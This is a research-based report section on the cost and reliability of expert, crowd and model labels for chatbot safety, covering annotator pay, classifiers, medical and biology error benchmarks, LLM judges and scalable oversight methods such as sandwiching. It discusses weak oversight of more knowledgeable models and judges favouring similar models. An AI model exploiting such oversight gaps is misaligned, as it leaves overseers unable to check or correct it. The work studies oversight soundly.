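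Another option is to keep every expert's label. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, then training models on the range of labels instead of an average. A developer could also have a person review contested responses, or make the chatbot more cautious on subjects where experts disagree. For a crisis line, the developer could give more weight to labels from psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger.

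Keeping each expert's rating preserves information that averaging destroys, but it also preserves mistakes. If one of three pharmacists overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, the data will show a two-to-one split on a question of fact. A filter must either block a response or let it through, so someone still has to decide how many objections are enough. A general chatbot also cannot reliably tell whether the next user is in crisis or just curious, which makes it hard to choose one approach in advance.

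A developer might instead require unanimity before giving a response the most severe label. Suppose that each of three experts independently notices 80 per cent of serious hazards and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless responses:

| Experts who must flag a response | Hazards caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

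Requiring experts to be unanimous almost eliminates false alarms, so it makes sense when a severe label leads to something drastic, such as closing a user's account. But it misses nearly half of the hazards, even when each expert is quite good.

A unanimity rule would also remove severe labels from real panels' ratings. The published figures from Bentley and colleagues imply that in about 32 of their 450 sets of ratings, one clinician chose "high potential for harm" while another chose "best practice". All of these sets would lose the severe label. The developer could instead require all three experts to agree that a response is safe, but with the experts in the table, the developer would then withhold one harmless answer in seven.

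## What expert judgement costs and how it is stretched

The three experts on a panel must each read every response, and experts charge far more than crowd annotators. Companies rarely publish what they pay for safety labels, so the best evidence comes from research papers, job advertisements and journalists.

### Advertised and paid rates

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 51,000 safety prompts and responses in 13 language settings, based on rules from AI regulations. The project recruited crowd annotators through Prolific to check the labels, telling them that "No prior expertise is required". It also used Prolific to recruit legal professionals, who checked that the rules matched the regulations. The paper reports what the project paid both groups.

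Job advertisements offer specialists much more than those lawyers received. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, gives median advertised rates for 4 December 2026, taken from the job boards of companies that hire people to train AI. The table below also uses the same site's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* for the median across all such work, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) for the highest rate.

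| Work | Hourly rate | Paid or advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd annotators checking safety labels | $12 | Paid |
| Legal professionals checking rules | $30 | Paid |
| All AI training work | $50 (median) | Advertised |
| Red teaming and AI safety, open to US residents | $90 (median) | Advertised |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 to $180 (medians of different platforms) | Advertised |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $24 to $300 (medians of different platforms) | Advertised |
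| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | Advertised |

The job site discloses in *AI Training Coding Jobs* that it may earn a commission when somebody signs up through its links, so it has an interest in making the work look attractive. However, the platforms set the rates, and the wide ranges suggest that a physician's or a lawyer's judgement has no single price.

Contractors may also earn much less than the advertisements imply. Lora Kelley reports in *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star, that the start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour. Either most of them work short hours or many earn well below the advertised rates. Earnings vary widely. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who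 reportedly made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

### The move towards specialists

AI companies increasingly want people with professional training. In September 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 annotators, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which cites Business Insider. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 employees from data annotation team* (2025) puts the cut at around a third of the annotation team. xAI told staff it no longer needed most of its "generalist AI tutor positions". At about the same time, it said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including medicine and safety, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). A month later, investors valued Mercor, which pays doctors, lawyers and other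 professionals to train AI, at $10 billion, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

Professional training does not guarantee careful labels when working conditions are bad. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for an investigation that The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026 (translated into Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Nearly all said that as a project went on, the requirements grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell. Monitoring software recorded one television writer's hours to the second. He began switching it off while he read the instructions, so that he would seem faster, and then worked unpaid whenever he ran over the limit. After a retail specialist's limit for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the software and asked two chatbots for help.

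The companies forbid chatbot help and say they need the software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. If an expert uses a chatbot anyway, the developer unknowingly pays expert rates for judgements with the chatbot's blind spots. Most of these workers were writing tasks and rubrics or grading general answers, so the interviews don't show how often this happens with safety labels.

### The price of 100,000 labels

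Suppose a developer wants labels for 100,000 responses and each takes five minutes to judge. One label per response would take 8,333 hours. The table uses assumed rates of $12 an hour for a crowd annotator and $100 for an expert, excluding platform fees.

| Who labels the responses | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One crowd annotator | 8,333 | $100,000 |
| One expert | 8,333 | $833,000 |
| Three experts | 25,000 | $2.5 million |
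| One crowd annotator, then one expert for the doubtful 5% | 8,750 | $142,000 |

The developer could buy eight crowd labels for the price of one expert label. That is good value for labelling insults and threats, but not for labelling a hazard that none of the eight crowd workers has heard of.

A recipe may take only five minutes to judge, but some technical answers take much longer. The *SciHazard* specialists, who checked each claim against the literature, averaged 1.47 hours per response. At that pace, one expert label for every response would cost $14.7 million.

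These sums are small for the largest companies. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting firm's blog post, cites a Time investigation's estimate that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on data from people. If that is right, three expert labels for each of 100,000 responses would cost 0.25% of that budget. A leading lab could afford this for one data set, though probably not for everything its models write. A university group would struggle to pay for even one expert label per response.

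### Scarce specialists and delay

Even a rich company may not be able to hire enough specialists. Twenty of them, each labelling for ten hours a week, would take about 42 weeks to label the 100,000 responses once, and almost two and a half years to label them three times. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model that wrote them, and the new model might make different mistakes.

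Hiring more people shortens the wait in a large profession such as nursing. Hiring is harder in a field such as work with dangerous pathogens, where few people have practical experience and most of them have other jobs. The three SecureBio biologists who tested GPT-5.5 spent about 22 hours on it, enough time for about 264 labels at five minutes per label.

### The security cost of more annotators

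Labelling also exposes the material to every annotator. This hardly matters for accidental hazards such as botulism from garlic oil, which health agencies want everyone to know about. But a chatbot's answer may contain information that could help someone cause deliberate harm, and each extra annotator is another person who could copy, lose or misuse it.

If each annotator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking something, the chance that at least one of n annotators does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1 per cent for 10 people and 26 per cent for 300. The true risk is unknown, but leaks don't require bad intentions. The retail specialist in Dzieza's investigation pasted her prompt into outside chatbots because she was short of time, although her industry relies on code names and strict confidentiality agreements.

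An expert's labels can be sensitive. A chatbot may produce many technical answers on a dangerous subject, most of them wrong. Once a specialist has recorded which ones would work, the labelled set is more useful to an attacker than the answers alone. This risk grows with the detail in the label, so a score for whether a procedure would work needs more protection than a note that the model refused.

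Developers can limit the risk of showing annotators dangerous material with background checks, secure computers and small teams, but each of these makes specialists scarcer and the work slower. They can also divide the material so that nobody sees much of it, but an annotator who sees only one answer can't notice that it becomes dangerous when combined with another. Developers may therefore want to use large expert panels for accident hazards and a few vetted specialists for material that someone could misuse.

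### Sending experts only the doubtful cases

The cheapest arrangement in the cost table that involves experts has crowd annotators label all 100,000 responses and mark 5 per cent as doubtful. Experts then judge those 5,000 for about $42,000. If the doubtful responses include most of the hazards, the developer gets nearly all the benefit of expert labels for about a sixth of the cost.

Experts see a subtle hazard only if the crowd annotators had doubts about the response that contains it. Suppose 1,000 of the responses contain subtle hazards and the annotators have doubts about 300 of them. Even flawless experts can catch only those 300. Paying three experts to read each doubtful response would not recover the other 700, because they are among the 95,000 that no expert reads.

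The developer could instead choose by subject and send experts every response about medicines, household chemicals, food storage or building work. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with garlic in oil can still recognise that the question is about storing food. If these subjects made up a fifth of the responses, the experts' share of the bill would rise to $167,000. The method depends on a good list of subjects and on matching each one with the right expert, since a chef might approve the garlic recipe just as the annotator did.

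### Random audits

The developer can use an audit to estimate how many hazards the cheaper labels miss. After experts have judged the doubtful responses, they also label a random sample of the remaining 95,000. In the example, a sample of 5,000 would cost another $42,000 and contain about 37 of the 700 missed hazards. Because the sample covers one response in 19, the developer multiplies the number of hazards found by 19 to estimate the total. The estimate would vary by chance, but in about 95 per cent of audits it would fall between roughly 480 and 920.

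The developer would then know that the labels had missed hundreds of hazards, but about 660 of them would remain in the data. The audit is more useful if the hazards it finds have something in common. If ten of the 37 involve food sealed away from air, the developer can search the rest of the data for similar advice, or add the topic to the list of topics that always go to an expert.

An audit's accuracy also depends on the auditors. The safety professionals in the quarry study overlooked 39 per cent of the hazards. If the auditors did the same, the estimate would be about 430 instead of 700, and nothing in the audit would reveal the shortfall. Having a second expert read part of the sample independently would help, unless both experts had the same gap in their knowledge.

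### Reusing an expert's written criteria

Experts can write down what to look for and leave the reading to a model, as HealthBench's physicians did. The saving depends on how often the developer reuses each rubric. *HelpBench* had 450 rubrics and 40,500 responses, or 90 responses per rubric. If one expert spends two hours writing a rubric and another spends an hour checking it, at $100 an hour, the rubric costs $300, or $3.33 per response. An expert who spent five minutes reading each response would cost $8.33 per response. The rubric becomes cheaper after 36 responses, leaving aside the cost of running the model.

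Rubrics suit benchmarks and training prompts, which developers reuse, but not live conversations, where most questions are new and have no rubric. Even for a familiar question, a rubric covers only the dangers its writer thought of.

A written policy covers more cases, because one rule can apply to thousands of questions. Zhao and colleagues had a model extract rules from 17 regulatory sources. Five models then judged whether each prompt or response broke the relevant rule, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four models agreed. Three legal professionals rated ten samples in each language setting for how faithfully the rules reflected the regulations, and gave an average of 4.4 out of 5. If each person rated every sample, they gave 390 ratings in total, for a set of 51,000 items.

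A written rule can still be hard to apply. Crowd annotators who read the rule beside each item agreed with the models' labels 88 per cent of the time on simple prompts, but only 73 per cent on responses, which the researchers had deliberately made borderline. Even when ten annotators voted on each response, about one label in six lost or tied. The models may have been right in those cases, but the legal professionals checked only the rules, not the responses.

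The researchers also discarded items on which the models disagreed. That makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may remove cases that specialist knowledge would have settled. A general rule against unsafe food advice leaves its readers to work out which advice is unsafe. To make that clear, the policy would have to name the garlic, the oil and the temperature, and do the same for every other hazard its readers might not know.

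### A classifier trained on professionals' grades

A developer can also use expert labels to train a classifier, which learns from examples and can then judge new responses very cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built one to protect participants in an experiment on personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes the experiment, in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, careers or relationships. About three quarters of those who discussed such issues said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice, so a dangerous suggestion could have seriously harmed them.

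Pareto's *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety* describes how the company recruited licensed clinicians, occupational coaches and family or relationship counsellors to write rubrics and grade examples of advice from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). Two experts graded each of 6,707 examples, and a third joined in if their grades differed by more than one level. At five minutes a grade and $100 an hour, two grades for each example would cost about $112,000.

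The third expert did not settle every important dispute. Luettgau and colleagues treated advice above level 1 as harmful, so if one clinician gave a 1 and the other a 2, they disagreed about whether the advice was safe. But that gap was too small to bring in the third expert.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the grades. One version predicted the exact level of harm and was right 70 per cent of the time. Another only separated safe advice from harmful advice, and did much better:

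| Model | Accuracy on safe versus harmful advice |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instructions only | 77% |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the experts' grades | 96% |

This test counted levels 0 and 1 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as harmful, and left out level 2. Level 2 advice is probably the hardest to classify, so the 96 per cent figure would probably have been lower if the test had included it.

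During the experiment, the classifier checked every reply before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o wrote a new one if the classifier objected. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09 per cent of all replies may have contained harmful advice. Without the classifier, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these potentially harmful replies. Pareto concludes that "zero harmful messages were delivered", but the estimate leaves out any harmful advice that the classifier missed. The researchers add that no participants reported seeing harmful content. This is reassuring about insults or cruelty, but not about subtle hazards, which participants could not be expected to recognise.

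Luettgau and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4o to follow best practice did not measurably change how often it gave harmful advice. Pareto's title presents this as a general rule about prompts, but 22 people are too few to rule out a worthwhile effect.

### Whether a small set of expert labels is enough

The institute's classifier is good evidence for the view that developers need relatively few expert labels. Fewer than 7,000 graded examples reduced the small model's errors from 23 per cent to 4 per cent, and the model then checked thousands of conversations without an expert reading each reply. Snow and colleagues likewise used a small set of expert labels to improve crowd workers' combined answers, though only on language tasks. On this view, a developer should pay for a few thousand careful judgements and let a model extend them to everything else.

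GPT-4o had an error rate of only 7 per cent without any training on the experts' grades, so a general model released in 2024 already contained much of the relevant knowledge. A developer with a stronger model may therefore need even fewer expert labels. But the low error rate may also mean that most of the test examples were fairly easy, and a small set of expert labels is least likely to be enough for the difficult ones.

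Small sets can easily miss rare hazards. If a kind of hazard appears in one response in 10,000, a random selection of 6,707 responses has a 51 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. Pareto made sure that its examples covered every level of harm, which is better than choosing at random but does not ensure that they cover every kind. The grades also concern only health, careers and relationships, so a classifier trained on them would have to rely on the underlying model's earlier training to recognise hazards involving solvents or load-bearing walls.

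Professionals could estimate how much the classifier missed by reading a random sample of the replies it let through. If they read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged replies contained a danger they would recognise. At five minutes a reply and $100 an hour, the reading would cost $25,000.

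## Whether models detect hazards that people miss

In the UK institute's tests, GPT-4o distinguished safe advice from harmful advice 93 per cent of the time without training on the experts' grades. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about medicine, chemistry and engineering, so a developer may hope that a model will detect hazards that its annotators miss.

To detect a hazard that people miss, a model has to know the relevant fact, notice without a hint that a text conflicts with it, and report the problem without also flagging many harmless texts. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether garlic in oil can cause botulism knows the fact, but it also has to bring up botulism without being asked when it reads a recipe for garlic oil. If it warns about botulism in every salad dressing as well, people will soon ignore its warnings.

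A test of knowledge can't establish the other two abilities. Justen found that leading models outscored experts on several biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but notes that most such benchmarks measure what models know rather than what they can do.

Researchers can test all three abilities at once by planting mistakes. They take sound texts, insert a known mistake into some of them, and count how many mistakes each reviewer finds and how many sound texts the reviewer wrongly flags. They don't need a panel of experts to agree on the right answer, because they inserted the mistakes themselves. However, planted mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, and the reviewers know they are looking for mistakes.

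### Medical notes with planted errors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, just over half of which contain one planted error. The error may be in the diagnosis, the treatment, the choice of drug, the next step in care or the organism causing an infection. Most of the texts come from medical exam questions, with a right or wrong answer written into the case description. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems in Washington state. Medical students planted errors in half of these notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. These contradictions make it fair to expect a reviewer to find the error, but they are also clues that a chatbot's answer may not contain.

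Two doctors reviewed 569 of the 925 test notes, and the researchers ran nine models on all 925. A reviewer who flagged all 925 notes would have been right 51 per cent of the time.

| Reviewer | Right about whether the note had an error | Also right about which sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 80% | 66% |
| Doctor 2 | 72% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 69% | 60% |
| o1-preview | 67% | 61% |
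| GPT-4o | 66% | 57% |

The models differed greatly in ways that these scores don't show. OpenAI's o1-preview flagged 95 per cent of the notes that contained errors, and it beat both doctors on every type of error. But its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 62 per cent of the correct notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 63 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged about 22 per cent of the correct notes.

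False alarms matter more when errors are rare. *MExAS* (2026), a test of how well AI agents search large collections, combines some of the MEDEC texts with notes made from other medical exams. Only 189 of its 4,676 documents, or 4 per cent, contain an error. A reviewer with o1-preview's detection and false-alarm rates would find 180 of the errors and wrongly flag about 2,770 correct notes, so only one flag in 16 would be correct. With Claude's rates, the reviewer would find 118 errors and raise about 980 false alarms.

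A model can also flag a note correctly for a bad reason. One note described a 23-year-old man who lost consciousness while pitching in a baseball game. It gave the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, although nobody had heard a heart murmur. Both doctors and four OpenAI models changed the diagnosis to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also flagged the note, but its correction added a murmur, which made the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

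In another case, neither the doctors nor the models found the planted error. A tired, pale woman with stomach pain had received a stool test for hidden blood, but according to the benchmark she should have been referred for an endoscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera. One doctor and Claude found no error in the note. The other doctor objected to something else, and the OpenAI models changed unrelated details. The benchmark's answer may be debatable in cases like this. *MExAS* leaves out MEDEC's errors of management, treatment and medication because their answers are more open-ended, though these are also the errors most like bad advice from a chatbot.

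The models are two years old, and current ones may do much better. Ben Abacha and colleagues suspect that familiar text helped o1-preview, which correctly judged 73 per cent of the exam-based notes and 58 per cent of the private hospital notes. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the hospital notes, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

*MEDIC* (2024), another evaluation of medical models, lists the limit of one error per note as a weakness of the benchmark. The instructions also told the models that each text was correct or contained exactly one error, which no one can assume of a chatbot's answer. *MedErrBench* (2026), a newer benchmark in several languages, criticises MEDEC for using only one language and covering too few kinds of error.

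### Errors in laboratory protocols

BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, applies a similar test to ordinary biology protocols, the written instructions for laboratory procedures. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a model has to identify the mistake that would make an experiment fail and ignore changes that don't affect the result. The protocols cover 11 common techniques, such as DNA sequencing. The model answers in its own words, and another model grades the answer.

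The harmless changes are a useful part of the design, because a model can't score well by objecting to everything unusual. The four open models in the report did poorly:

| Model | BioLP-bench score |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% |
| Code World Model | 17.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.5% |

LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* lists a higher score, 37.0 per cent, for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which xAI has since replaced with newer versions. The benchmark can't show whether models outperform experienced scientists, because the people it compared them with were all graduate students. It also counts mistakes that spoil an experiment, many of which would not hurt anyone.

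Two models with about the same score on ProtocolQA, a test of protocol comprehension, can differ by a factor of two on BioLP-bench. *BioProBench*, which draws on 27,000 human-written protocols, found that ten models had a good general understanding of protocols but did significantly worse on other tasks. A model that can explain a protocol therefore may not be able to check it.

Some newer tests don't use invented mistakes. *K-Bench* (2026) describes one from the software company Benchling, whose researchers took test items from scientists' edits to published protocols. Real edits are better evidence of what goes wrong in practice, although a scientist may edit a protocol for convenience rather than to fix a mistake.

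xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 was the strongest model in a LatchBio test at refusing disguised hazardous tasks while still completing routine biological work. The test measures false alarms as well as detection, but because its hazards are disguised, a model that learns to spot suspicious requests might do well on it and still miss an honest mistake in a protocol.

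### Model judges and specialists

Developers more often use models to judge responses than to search for planted errors. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgements with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 questions for each field, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered each one. The experts and GPT-4 then chose the better answer to each question. In a follow-up, ten lay people per field chose between the same pairs of answers.

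| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with experts, when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with lay people, when told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, but less often than they agreed with one another. Telling it to act as an expert raised its agreement with them by 4 points, which could come from one question in 25.

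The explanations suggest what GPT-4 missed. A psychologist called one response harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that another response did not warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not flag the serious problems that experts raised, and often just repeated details from the responses. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a patient.

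The researchers suspect that GPT-4 agreed with lay people because its developers had trained it on lay people's preferences. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Lay people and GPT-4 may simply both have favored detailed answers. The researchers also asked which response was better, not whether either was dangerous, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about safety labels.

### Judging answers to questions the judge can't answer

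*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a judge's knowledge limits how well it judges. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with correct answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, collected 1,200 responses from six models, and had people mark each response correct or incorrect three times. The financial professionals marked the responses to their own questions. The researchers then removed the unclear cases, and five of the models judged the remaining responses.

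The researchers split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. They also compared judges that worked alone with judges that could see a correct answer written by a person. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa:

| Judge | Could answer: alone | Could answer: with correct answer | Could not answer: alone | Could not answer: with correct answer |
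|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Model judges working alone did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. Letting a judge write its own answer first did not solve the problem, because it then compared the response with its own mistake. A correct answer from a person helped every judge, and with these answers the small Qwen model could judge better than GPT-4o could without them.

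Judges did worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. The researchers altered the correct answers slightly so that each reached a false conclusion. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, this lowered the judges' average kappa from 0.46 to 0.21. An expert who overlooks a hazard when writing a reference answer could therefore make a judge more likely to misjudge a response. Model-written references are risky too, because 15 of the 40 that came with the existing benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning. But GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as people's once a person had checked them, so developers can save experts some of the writing.

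These questions had clear answers, and the judges marked correctness rather than harm, but the result is still relevant to subtle hazards. A judge with no information about botulism in garlic oil is like one that can't answer a finance question, and an expert's note about the danger serves as the reference answer. The leading models of late 2026 have much broader knowledge than GPT-4o had, so they will have such gaps less often. They may still have them for the rarest hazards, where a developer has few other ways to check the models' judgments.

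A developer can use a small set of expert labels to correct a judge's average errors. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, even the best statistical correction cannot reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

Similar problems have appeared in law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and another model's grades for their answers differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

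### A jury without physicians

*No-Harm-Jury* replaces the single judge with five small open models. One of them, Ministral-14B, answered 3,000 medical questions, but 151 of its answers were empty. All five models then scored the other 2,849 from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as factual errors, stereotyping and needless expense. The system takes the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and labels an answer "Critical" if any median reaches 0.4. It gave that label to 13 per cent of the answers to one set of exam questions, 9 per cent of those to another set, and 3 per cent of those to questions about research papers.

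The models had distinct scoring habits:

| Model | Average score | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.158 | Strictest; scored social harm at twice the jury's average |
| Nemotron-30B | 0.117 | Used 28 different scores; most sensitive to privacy |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.110 | Scored factual harm at 0.4 times the jury's average, and psychological harm at 1.5 times |
| OLMo-32B | 0.081 | Used only seven different scores, and three of them nearly all the time |
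| Ministral-14B | 0.072 | Most lenient overall |

According to the paper, Ministral may have been lenient because it was scoring its own answers. Ministral and Gemma gave very different scores on average, but their scores had the highest correlation of any pair (0.53), so they agreed more on how the answers ranked than on how bad each one was.

The paper argues that the median suppresses each model's biases. It does suppress a bias that only one or two of the five models have, but it also suppresses correct high scores when only one or two models detect a hazard. The median reaches 0.4 only if at least three models score the answer that high, so if Nemotron alone detects a dangerous dose, its score cannot change the verdict.

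No physician labelled the answers, so nobody knows whether Gemma detects real harms that the others miss or just flags more answers. The paper tests how well each model can separate Critical answers from low-harm ones, and all five can. But the jury's own ratings determined which answers were Critical, so this shows only that each model tends to agree with a combined rating it contributed to. If all five models miss a danger, the answer counts as harmless. Even a few hundred physician labels would let the researchers estimate how often this happens, and whether a strict model catches enough real harms to justify its false alarms.

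### What a model learns from labels that miss hazards

Before developers train a model on crowd annotators' labels, it has usually learned about the world from other text. For example, it may have trained on the CDC's advice on garlic before it trained on a label that marked a garlic recipe as safe. The model could learn from the labels what "harmful" means, and might then apply that idea to dangers its annotators had never heard of.

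There is some evidence that a model can become more accurate than the source of its training labels. Burns and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones and found that the larger model could end up more accurate than its teacher, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The teachers' average accuracy was 79.2 per cent. The larger models averaged 75.1 per cent before training on the teachers' labels and 82.5 per cent afterwards.

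Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the teachers got wrong but the larger models could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the teachers' labels instead, the larger models still got 72 per cent of these questions right, so they did not simply copy their teachers' mistakes.

But training also rewards a model for matching its annotators. Suppose that one annotator labels each response and that 10 per cent of annotators would flag a recipe for garlic in oil. A classifier that fits the labels as well as possible will give such recipes a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If the developer blocks only responses above 50 per cent, the recipe won't be blocked. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent would block it and cause few false alarms, as long as annotators seldom flag harmless recipes. If no annotator ever flags garlic in oil, however, a classifier that predicts the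 labels perfectly will always pass it.

Whether the model does this depends on which rule it learns. "Flag what is dangerous" and "flag what annotators would call dangerous" give the same answer for threats, slurs and most other responses. They differ on subtle hazards, where the labels fit the second rule. A model trained on only a few such examples might still learn the first rule and treat those labels as noise, but it is more likely to learn the second if the examples are many and consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) says that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit the labellers' biases. Goel's results suggest that this is not inevitable, but those experiments used general language tasks and did not test labels that were consistently wrong about one kind of danger.

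A developer could test whether a trained model still recognizes a hazard by asking it whether a recipe is safe and whether the same recipe could cause botulism. A model that answers "yes" to both can still identify the risk, but training has taught it not to use that information when judging safety.

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to criticise code, was an early example of a model that caught its annotators' mistakes. OpenAI trained it on programs in which contractors had planted bugs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did and found errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless. Like o1-preview on the medical notes, it also reported problems that did not exist. Later methods give the model more information to check against. For example, the checklist method in *SciHazard* searches the web for each claim before it scores a response.

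### Mistakes that models share

If one model misses a hazard, a developer can ask another, but the second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measure how similar two models are with a variant of Cohen's kappa. Their measure defines chance agreement as how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64 per cent of the time and they would choose the same wrong option 1.3 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so chance agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

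In a study of 130 open models, those with higher accuracy also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern with other data. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how similar the mistakes of today's leading models are when they look for hazards.

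Models also give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama 51 per cent. Even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy, all nine judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own. A judge from another company may therefore still not be independent of the model it marks.

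When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote discarded a right answer on about 14 per cent of the questions.

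For subtle hazards, the overlap between a model's mistakes and its annotators' matters more than either one's score. If an annotator and a model each catch 80 per cent of hazards, together they catch 96 per cent if their misses are independent, but only 80 per cent if they miss the same ones. A weaker model that catches half of what the annotator misses would bring the total to 90 per cent, even if it caught nothing else. Ben Abacha and colleagues report how many planted errors each doctor and model found, but not how many of the errors missed by the doctors were found by a model.

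## Whether overseers can use a warning they cannot check

A model that catches hazards its annotator misses improves the labels only if the annotator acts on its warnings. Suppose a model warns that a recipe for garlic in oil could cause botulism, but the annotator has never heard of this risk and the recipe looks harmless. If annotators accept every such warning, they will pass on all the model's false alarms, but if they reject every warning that sounds unlikely, they will label this recipe safe, as they would have without the model. Anyone who oversees a model that knows more than they do has the same problem.

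### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a type of experiment for studying this problem. Its opening example was medical advice. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, had been trained on so much text about illness that it could plausibly give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could train it to give its best advice, and how they could tell whether it had done so.

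The proposal, known as sandwiching, places the model between a group of people who know less about a task and a group who know more. Cotra's own suggestions included having people who can't program train a model to write code, and having people who speak only one language train a translator. An experiment on subtle hazards might go like this:

1. Microbiologists label a set of recipes, and the researchers put these labels aside.
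2. Crowd annotators label the same recipes with some form of help, such as a model that explains technical terms or finds relevant papers.
3. The researchers train a model on the crowd annotators' labels.
4. They compare the annotators' labels and the trained model's judgements with the microbiologists' labels.

If the results match, the help has made up for the annotators' lack of training.

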